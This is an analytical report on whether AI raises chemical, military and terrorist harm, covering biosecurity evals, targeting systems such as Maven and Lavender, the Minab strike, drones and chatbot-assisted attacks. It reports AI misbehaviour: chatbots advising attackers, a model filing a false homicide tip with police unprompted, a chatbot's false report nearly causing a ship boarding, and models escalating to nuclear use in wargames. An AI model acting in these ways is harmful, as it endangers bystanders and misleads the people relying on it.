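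OpenAI's approach looks similar. The chapter on biological and chemical capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its main tests under "High biological capabilities" and "Critical biological capabilities". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new ones. In the first, the model must predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the second, it must invent new methods in computational biology, and in the third, it must run a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. Only the second is close to chemistry, because its tasks include predicting the properties of molecules.

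Independent testing of the same model also concentrated on biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model for nearly three weeks and had access to a version without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capabilities. This is better evidence than a developer's own claims, but it provides little information about chemical weapons.

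*Mind the Chemical Gap* argues that using biology as a proxy for chemistry leaves chemical risks undertested. The essay attributes this criticism to the OPCW's March 2026 report on AI, but it cites a commentary from November 2025, four months before the report, and quotes no passage in which the OPCW makes the criticism. The argument should therefore be judged on its own merits.

Developers had understandable reasons to start with biology. A biological agent can spread from person to person, so the worst case is far worse than with a chemical weapon, and a company with limited time should probably test for the worst case first. Many of the relevant abilities are also general, so a model that makes up quantities and overlooks practical problems in virology will probably do the same in chemistry.

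Biological results are a less reliable proxy for judging how much difference a model makes to chemical risk, since that depends on what would otherwise have stopped the attacker. *Mind the Chemical Gap* points out that starting materials, supply chains and signs of production differ between chemical and biological weapons. A combined warning system based on biological results could also miss a rise in chemical risk.

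Biological tests may understate how much a model helps with chemistry, because chemistry depends less on tacit knowledge. If Danzig is right that a trained person can follow a chemical recipe, a better recipe helps a chemist more than a biologist. But the tests may also overstate the danger. A biological agent can multiply, whereas every gram of a chemical agent has to be made, so advice alone contributes less to a mass-casualty attack. Models also appeared stronger in biology than in chemistry on AISI's question sets, at least in 2025.

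My best guess from this would be that models help more with small chemical efforts than with large ones, but nobody has tested it.

### Precaution and measurement

A High or CB-1 rating is a decision about safeguards, and a developer can reasonably make it while believing that the model probably falls short. Let *p* be the chance that the model really has the dangerous capability, *B* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the honest users they inconvenience. Safeguards are worthwhile when

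*p × B > C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a model needs safeguards (*p*), that the benefit of having them if it does is 100 (*B*), and that their downsides amount to 5 (*C*). The expected benefit is 20, which is greater than 5, so the developer should add the safeguards even though there is an 80% chance that the model doesn't need them. When the possible harm is a mass-casualty attack, even a small *p* can be enough to justify safeguards.

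OpenAI has reasoned in roughly this way since its *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as High and activated the matching safeguards, while stating in the full card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice in the way the threshold describes. Anthropic went a step further with Mythos 5.1, restricting access to the model's more sensitive biological abilities even though it judged the model to be below CB-2.

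Rating a model as dangerous before there is proof is sensible, because the proof might be an attack. But a precautionary rating is poor evidence that the model would help someone obtain a chemical weapon. A High rating for chemical weapons means the company could not rule the danger out. The company may not have tried very hard to rule it out for chemistry, because the biological results were enough to settle the rating.

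Precaution can also lead developers to measure less. Anthropic notes that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it. It may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. This makes sense for the company, because a more precise answer would not change what it does, but others still need that answer. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove, so its decision to release depends on what the model can do. A government choosing between tighter controls on chemicals and tighter controls on AI needs an estimate of how much the AI adds, and "we could not rule it out" is of little help.

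## How does AI change the harm done by conventional weapons in war?

Armed forces already use AI to find targets and steer weapons, so the evidence on conventional weapons comes from real wars. This evidence is more direct than any available for chemical weapons, but it is hard to interpret. Researchers cannot compare the same battle with and without the software, and most people who know how well it worked either cannot talk about it or have a reason to blame someone else.

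### What armies use in 2026

Militaries make heavy use of AI systems that support targeting. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use it to list targets of a given kind, rank them by importance, and get suggestions on which unit should attack and with which weapons. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.

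Both sides in Ukraine fly some partly autonomous drones. A pilot chooses the target on a video screen, and software steers the drone for the last stretch, so it can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. Most small attack drones in the war have not had this software, so a pilot has had to steer them all the way.

Some autonomous weapon systems are decades old. Guns on warships shoot at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot, and Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives at it. These weapons target objects that are easy to recognise and nearly always military. Telling a soldier from a civilian is much harder, and *The weaponization of artificial intelligence* (Dresp-Langley, 2023) argues that autonomous weapons do not meet the legal requirement to do so. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya's civil war had used drones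 capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but the experts did not establish that the drones had killed anyone that way. There is still little public evidence that any army routinely lets machines select people to kill, but governments discussed curbs in Geneva in November 2026, according to Digital Journal's *'A moral red line'?* (2026).

### More strikes, and less time for each

The number of civilians who die in mistaken strikes is roughly

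*strikes × share that hit the wrong target × civilians killed per mistake*

Targeting software mainly affects the number of strikes and the share of them that are mistakes. It raises the number of strikes a headquarters can plan in a day. It could lower the share of mistakes by drawing on more information, or raise it by leaving people less time to check each one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force makes 100 strikes a day and 2% hit the wrong target. New software halves the error rate to 1% but lets the air force make 400 strikes a day. Mistaken strikes rise from two a day to four. The air force could truthfully report that its strikes had become more precise, even though it was killing more civilians than before.

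This matters less if the faster campaign is also shorter. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts it will be shorter. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him as saying that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Drones can cut the price of an attack from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds, so an army can afford to attack a single soldier or car. They also keep the attacker's own soldiers safer, which could either reduce or increase the harm to others. A pilot in a bunker has no need to shoot first in self-defence, but a government that expects few casualties of its own may be more willing to fight. Full autonomy would remove another limit, because an army could launch more weapons than it has people to control.

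### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The White House says US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools helped his staff go through vast amounts of data in seconds.

It is unknown how many of those strikes would have happened without Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the system condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes. But it also reports that the American military had been compiling its list of fixed targets in Iran for decades, and that it uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The opening strikes therefore depended a good deal on old lists and on the number of missiles and aircraft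 available. Maven probably made more difference afterwards, when commanders had to choose new targets quickly.

Speed did not end the war. Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list, but Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November.

### The school at Minab

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most reports say more than 150 people died, most of them children, but the exact toll is disputed. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, an American television station.

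The school had once been part of a military compound. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on satellite images and information from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

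The United States has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike, and President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had done it. The evidence against that is strong. American officials have anonymously told several news organisations that the United States did it. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that it was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission thought the Americans had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. The OPCW's investigators in Syria also use "reasonable grounds" as their standard of proof.

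The role of AI is much less certain. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agreed, and he added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September blamed bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why.

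Palantir's spokesperson said that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Klare writes that by May the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work because it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

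The Pentagon could settle some of this by releasing its investigators' findings, but they were still secret on 26 November. The investigators gave them to Cooper's command in April, and an official told KEYT that the delay after that was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

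The accounts differ less than their headlines do. All of them start with a record that was about nine years out of date, which would have put the school on a target list with or without AI. It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. Years of ordinary human review had not, which counts against blaming the software, but Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening assault left less time for extra confirmations. Over-reliance on Maven may well have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show that AI caused the strike.

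Another safeguard, the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, had been cut. Their number across the Defense Department had fallen by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20, and in Cooper's command from ten to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the launch. With a thousand targets in a day, one person working around the clock would have had less than a minute and a half for each, although much of the list could have been checked long before the war.

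### Gaza: who counts as a target

The software used at Minab worked from a list of places. Software used in Gaza also produced lists of people, according to Israeli intelligence officers.

Israel uses a system called the Gospel to propose buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army used to find about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that the machine produced 100 in one day during the 2021 war. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, described a second system, also called Lavender. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mostly checking that the person was male. They said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications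 were wrong, which would be about 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. The officers were anonymous and nobody outside the military has been able to audit the system, so these figures remain allegations. However, the allegations are detailed and come from several people with direct experience.

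The same officers said that, early in the war, commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, even a list with no errors would have led to very many civilian deaths. The software supplied names far faster than analysts could have, and people set the limit on how many bystanders could die with each target. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, but no published data show which attacks began with a machine's suggestion.

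### Drones in Ukraine

The best evidence on the effects of cheap drones comes from Ukraine. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. The UN's human rights monitors, in *Deadly Drones* (2025), counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Those deaths were about 3% of the roughly 13,000 civilian deaths the UN had verified by then. But the share was growing fast, and in January 2025 short-range drones caused 27% of civilian deaths, more than any other weapon.

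Human pilots caused nearly all of that harm. A pilot with a live video feed can usually see whether a target is a tank or a man on a bicycle, which makes many of the civilian deaths hard to explain as mistaken identity. Drones made these attacks cheap and easy with little help from AI.

AI's contribution is clearer in a drone's final approach to its target. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that software guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs between one and two drones per hit instead of almost seven, which cuts the cost of a hit by about four-fifths.

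Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Noticing a vehicle under a net is much harder than following one that a pilot has already picked out. Aero Center and other Ukrainian firms consider the risk to civilians too high to leave the final decision to software.

### Could cheap autonomous weapons become weapons of mass killing?

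The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that they could. He helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. A weapon that needs no operator can be launched in any number by a few people.
2. Such weapons will be cheap enough to buy by the hundred thousand.
3. They will be able to find and kill people reliably.
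4. Defences will not stop most of them.
5. Someone who has them will want to commit a massacre.

If all five hold, a small group could kill as many people as a nuclear or chemical weapon would, and could choose its victims.

Autonomy would remove the need for a pilot, which is a constraint in Ukraine. But people would still have to store, maintain and arm a hundred thousand drones, and move them close to their victims because small drones cannot fly far. That takes an organisation the size of an army unit, which is hard to hide.

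Price is a weaker objection. Ukraine and Russia each make millions of drones, many for a few hundred dollars apiece, so a hundred thousand would cost tens of millions of dollars. Most governments could afford that, but few other groups could. Whether smaller numbers of drones matter outside war is a separate question.

The Ukrainian evidence on reliability is only partly reassuring. Software that misses half of all camouflaged targets might miss far fewer civilians, because people in a city street don't hide from drones the way trained soldiers do. But most people can go indoors, and a drone cheap enough to buy in bulk carries too small a charge to do much damage to a solid building.

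*Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (Scharre, 2017) argued that the film ignored countermeasures, some as simple as wire netting. Russell and three colleagues replied that nobody has a defence that would work for a whole population. Events since then partly support both views. Armies in Ukraine have put up netting over roads, jammed radio links and shot drones down, and a large share of drones fail. But jamming does little against a weapon that no longer needs a radio link, and after years of war drones still kill civilians near the front.

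Governments have had the means to kill a city's people since at least the air raid on Tokyo in 1945, but drones could give them more motive. Drones could kill some residents, spare others, and leave the buildings standing. That might make a massacre more attractive to a government that wants the city, or easier to deny.

The argument is strongest for a state attacking people who have no defences and nowhere to shelter. Deaths in the thousands or tens of thousands seem possible in such an attack without any great technical advance. The argument currently fails for a few people acting alone, mostly because of logistics. Progress in AI would strengthen the premise about finding people more than the other premises, so if the software improved rapidly, the danger would not rise as fast.

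### Could better information spare civilians?

Supporters of military AI argue that most civilian deaths come from ignorance or haste, and that machines can help with both. The Minab strike is a good example for their case. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. If the feature was this easy to add, the military could probably have had it before the war. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that US Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

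Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that only copies current military practice can make that kind of error faster.

Better aim doesn't help when the wrong target has been chosen. The Tomahawk missiles at Minab seem to have hit the building on the target list. Lewis found a similar problem in Afghanistan. Using classified data from 2010 and 2011, he concluded that an American drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft, even though drones can watch a target for hours. Differences in training and missions may explain part of the gap, but the finding shows that a weapon with better sensors can still harm civilians more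 often.

Data on the software itself are scarce and old. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then. The figures also measure only one step, recognising an object in a picture, so they are little help in estimating how often a strike hits the wrong place.

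Settling whether AI spares civilians would require comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without AI, for similar targets, but no military has published those figures. Someone would have to investigate what each strike hit, and the Pentagon has cut most of the staff who specialised in civilian harm. It is plausible that AI spares civilians, and the case is strong when it is used to check old target lists, but there is no good evidence that it has yet saved more people than have been killed in the extra strikes it makes possible.

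### Speed, error and escalation

AI could also affect how wars start and spread, which could matter more than any single strike. If software lets each side attack faster, the other has less time to check whether a warning is real and more reason to act before it is sure. Software can also produce false warnings. A government that sees an enemy drone open fire may be unable to tell whether the drone was ordered to fire or malfunctioned, so it may respond to a threat nobody intended.

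According to Torpey, US forces in the Middle East nearly boarded a Chinese-flagged ship after a chatbot used by an American special operations analyst produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Boarding it could have set off a confrontation between the United States and China, both nuclear powers.

People make such errors too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed mistakes by the overwhelmed crew. Uncrewed weapons can also help keep a crisis from escalating. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said that killing some 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and he might have decided differently if a pilot had died.

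Researchers have tried to study escalation by having language models play wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five models, all now long obsolete, in charge of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

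A newer study gives no sign that more capable models are more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give way, though full-scale nuclear attack was rare. The study had no human players for comparison, and models may treat nuclear war as a move like any other when the scenario is recognizably a game. Newer models have since replaced all three.

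No government is known to let a language model decide on war, so these games are most relevant to the use of models as advisers. A leader can refuse a confident recommendation to escalate, as long as there is time to ask where it came from. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly argues, based on the war on Iran, that analysts need to know when to question a machine's recommendations. That would also apply to an analyst using a chatbot to identify a ship.

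## Has AI made bombings, shootings and drone attacks outside war more likely or more deadly?

Most of the evidence on AI and conventional attacks outside war comes from chat logs that police found after an attack or an arrest. These logs leave little doubt that some attackers now consult chatbots, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the advice led to more attacks or more deaths.

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

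On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, shooting himself just before the explosion. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy supplies and how to get a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had supplied only information that was already public, according to Catalini (2025), *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*.

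The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune (2025). McMahill thought the soldier had planned something worse, and that the vehicle's steel sides had absorbed much of the force. Despite his military training and use of a chatbot, the soldier did less harm than he apparently intended. On the same day, an attacker in New Orleans killed 14 people by driving a truck into a crowd, a method that requires no technical advice.

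The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 is a better candidate for a case where AI mattered, because the bomb was very powerful. The Department of Justice says the bomb destroyed the clinic's building and damaged others nearby. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that officials called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California. The bomber died, and four bystanders needed hospital treatment.

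Prosecutors said records from an AI chat application showed the bomber researching explosives in January, the Long Beach Post reported. Three days later an alleged accomplice arrived, and the two men experimented in the bomber's garage for about two weeks. Prosecutors also accused the accomplice of supplying chemicals. The bomber therefore had materials, practice and a collaborator as well as a chatbot, and information about explosives was available long before chatbots were. The alleged accomplice died in custody in June 2025 while awaiting trial (McLaughlin 2025, *Suspected Accomplice of Palm Springs Bomber Dies After Being Found Unresponsive*), so no trial of either man will establish how much each kind of help contributed.

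### Shootings and later plots

The deadliest documented case is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school. ChatGPT had reportedly given the attacker advice about weapons for months beforehand (Al Jazeera, *The chatbot murder guide*, 2026).

Advice of that kind is easy to find elsewhere, and people carried out school shootings on this scale long before chatbots existed. The attacker may also have had human help, since in October US authorities charged a man from Washington State with conspiring to plan the attack. It is plausible that the months of conversation mattered more than any fact the chatbot supplied, because discussing a massacre as a practical problem could make it seem more normal or achievable, but the public evidence doesn't show that this happened here.

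Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, argues that chatbots are making mass shootings worse, and cites a case at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI for allegedly aiding violent acts, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *AI Report* (2026). The group's report and the lawsuit are reasons to examine the chat logs closely, but neither shows that the attacks would have failed without chatbots.

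In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect had used AI in the planning. The details of the case are still secret, so nobody outside the investigation can say what the AI contributed. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), an analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

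### Why the cases do not measure uplift

A list of attackers who used AI has no comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 plotters use a chatbot because 60% of people like them do. Six of those 60 carry out an attack, and so do four of the other 40. That is 10% of each group, so the uplift is zero, but newspapers can still report six AI-assisted attacks. As chatbots become more common, the number of such attacks will rise even if AI has no effect.

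AI use is also unusually visible because a chatbot can leave a dated, word-for-word record of what someone asked, while talking to a friend or reading a library book usually leaves no record. Journalists look for AI use too, as in Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026), about a police raid on a man's home during which 80 properties were evacuated. But the count could be too low, because investigators may not look for chat logs in every case, and a model that runs on someone's own computer may leave no record with a company.

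Tests of what chatbots will answer avoid the problem of visibility. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to DW. (ICCT describes the result as a third of the models giving helpful answers, which would be a different finding.) In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had produced feasible attack plans in its tests. It said the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

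Neither test had people try the same task without AI, as uplift trials do, or measured how many plans would succeed. Still, speed could matter, because weeks of research give a plotter time to lose interest or attract attention. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a public figure, and were detected through their internet searches on how to do it. Someone who gets the answer from a chatbot in one sitting has fewer chances to be caught, unless the chatbot company notices.

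### What the attack figures show

Terrorist attacks in the European Union, including failed and foiled ones, fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, according to the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) from Europol, the EU's police agency. If AI had already made terrorism much easier, the number should have risen.

| EU terrorist attacks | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded attacks | 58 | 45 |
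| Completed attacks | 34 | 22 |
| Deaths | 5 | 6 |

This is good evidence against a dramatic increase but very weak evidence against a small one. If attacks were independent and happened at a steady underlying rate of 50 a year, the annual count would still typically vary by about seven, while a 10% increase due to AI would add only five. Arrests for terrorist offences rose from 449 to 486, so better policing could also be hiding an increase in attempts.

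Security services report much the same. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of the reports date from 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

The methods attackers choose help explain why chatbots have made so little visible difference. Of the 45 attacks in 2025, 15 were stabbings, 11 bombings, 7 arson and 5 shootings. Europol lists no drone or chemical attack, though it gives no method for four cases. Stabbings don't require technical advice. Advice could help more with bombings, but Europol notes that jihadists who discussed complex methods lacked the experience or contacts to carry them out.

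Europol finds that extremists use AI mostly to make propaganda, including images, audio and video. They also use chatbots to spread material and attract recruits, and some use AI for preliminary research on attacks. Propaganda could make more people want to attack, which would raise the risk even if none of them became more competent. However, it is hard to show that a chatbot made someone violent, rather than the person's friends or the forums they used. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, questioned the evidence behind one prominent warning about chatbots radicalising people.

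### Armed groups and their drones

Organised groups may benefit more from AI than lone attackers because they can use it for longer and learn from their mistakes. The best evidence comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, and its offshoot, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. Both main factions had used AI to help with weapons, planning, security and reviewing past operations, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that they also had specialised units and internal training for using AI.

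Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that one former ISWAP member credited AI-assisted analysis with teaching the group to fight in smaller, better-coordinated units. If he is right, AI improved the group's results in a way that a list of bomb-making questions would not reveal. But advice can work badly without practice. The Decoder reports, from the same study, that ISWAP used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

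The interviews are strong evidence that these groups used AI, but much weaker evidence that it made them deadlier. Former fighters may not know why a raid succeeded, and an insurgent group already fighting an army improves for many other reasons. The interviewees were last involved in 2024, so they could not describe what current models would add.

Drones have spread to such groups as well. According to Acts Social's *Digital Shadows*, ISWAP's first direct attack with armed drones was an attempted strike by four drones on a military base in Borno, north-eastern Nigeria. Fighters also told Juelich that they had asked AI for advice on drone attacks. In Europe, extremists often show drones in their propaganda and are interested in using them, but have mostly used knives and fire in their attacks.

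The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke draw on a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, which holds that violent extremists tend to take up technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and on sale to anyone. Small drones fit that description well, and so do chatbots. On this theory, drone attacks could become much more common without any progress in AI, because an ordinary drone with a human pilot is already cheap and simple.

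The guidance software used in Ukraine would add little to a drone attack on a crowd at a market, because such crowds usually have no jammers. It would matter more if the attacker wanted to launch many drones at once with only one or two pilots. Good worldwide counts of drone attacks by armed groups are hard to find, so it is difficult to say how fast the danger is growing or how much of the growth is due to AI.

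### Small changes to a common danger

None of the cases above involved a chemical weapon. This is roughly what we would expect even if AI helped with both chemical and conventional attacks, because the Global Terrorism Database records an average of about 2,800 attacks a year, of which about seven are chemical.

A 1% increase in conventional attacks, which would be too small for any police force to detect, would therefore mean about 28 more attacks each year, four times the usual number of chemical incidents. If each killed one person on average (an invented but modest figure), they would add 28 deaths a year. Chemical terrorism kills about 19 people a year, so doubling the number of chemical attacks would add fewer deaths.

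The comparison assumes that chemical attacks will stay as small as they have been. An attack that killed 5,000 people, the high estimate for Halabja, would equal almost 180 years of those extra conventional deaths. So if AI raised the yearly chance of such an attack by more than about half a percentage point, the chemical risk would be larger again. Nobody can measure a change that small in so rare an event either. Juelich writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", but some former members told her the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

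### When should a company call the police?

The British Columbia government sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, alleging that they knew of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations and failed to prevent the attack. OpenAI has apologised for not alerting the authorities. Thirty more lawsuits over the shooting were filed at about the same time, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the dispute as a conflict between reporting threats and keeping users' conversations confidential.

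The case for reporting is that a company may hold the only clear warning of an attack, and refusing to answer does not stop someone who already has a gun. In Tumbler Ridge the conversations went on for months, so there was time to act, though it is unclear whether the police would have had grounds to intervene.

Flagging attackers is difficult because very few people who write about violence intend to commit it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that a filter flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 other people, including novelists, students and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm.

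People therefore have to review what the filter finds, and even they will make mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over apparent threats to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own a rifle but later told a newspaper that he was joking. Police did not charge or detain him. Anthropic's decision still looks right, given what it knew. Letting a model contact the police by itself would be riskier. In October, Al Jazeera reported that an Anthropic model had submitted a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia.

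Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, said that legally requiring companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far for me", though she found it hard to dismiss the worry that AI could help people commit mass killings. Her objection is weaker for a company that already screens conversations, since it has already intruded on its users' privacy. But people who expect a company to report them may stop talking about violent thoughts or switch to an unmonitored model, and then nobody gets a warning.

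American courts and legislatures have faced a similar problem with therapists. Since the Tarasoff case in California in the 1970s, many states have required or allowed therapists to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. A chatbot company knows less about its users than a therapist knows about a patient, so it should probably require more than a threat before calling the police, such as a named target and signs of preparation. An interest in weapons or a violent story would not be enough. In an ambiguous case, the company could suspend the account, but that may only send a determined user to another chatbot, whose developer knows nothing about the earlier conversations.

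## Where do AI, chemical and conventional risks multiply one another?

AI can affect several stages of a weapons effort at once, and the effects multiply. The table shows this with invented numbers for one kind of attack.

| | Without AI | With AI | With AI and stricter controls on materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Materials | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Production | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
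| Delivery | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.36% | 2.16% | 1.08% |
| Number of attempts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Successful attacks | 3.6 | 43.2 | 21.6 |

Without AI, the chance of getting through all four stages is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.36%. Raising the chance of a sound plan from 0.3 to 0.9 triples this to 1.08%. If AI also doubles the chance of getting through production, the success rate reaches 2.16%, six times the original. If twice as many people then try because planning is easier, there are twelve times as many successful attacks, although no single change was more than threefold. Controls that halve the chance of obtaining materials halve the number of successful attacks, whatever the chances at the other stages.

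### What the multiplication hides

The calculation treats the stages as independent, so everyone who gets through planning has the same chance of completing the remaining stages. But people who can plan an attack without AI are probably also better at carrying one out. In the example, 300 of the original 1,000 attempts get through planning without AI, and 1.2% of those succeed. With AI, another 600 get through planning. If only 0.2% of these additional attempts succeed, they add 1.2 successful attacks to the original 3.6, so the total rises by a third instead of tripling.

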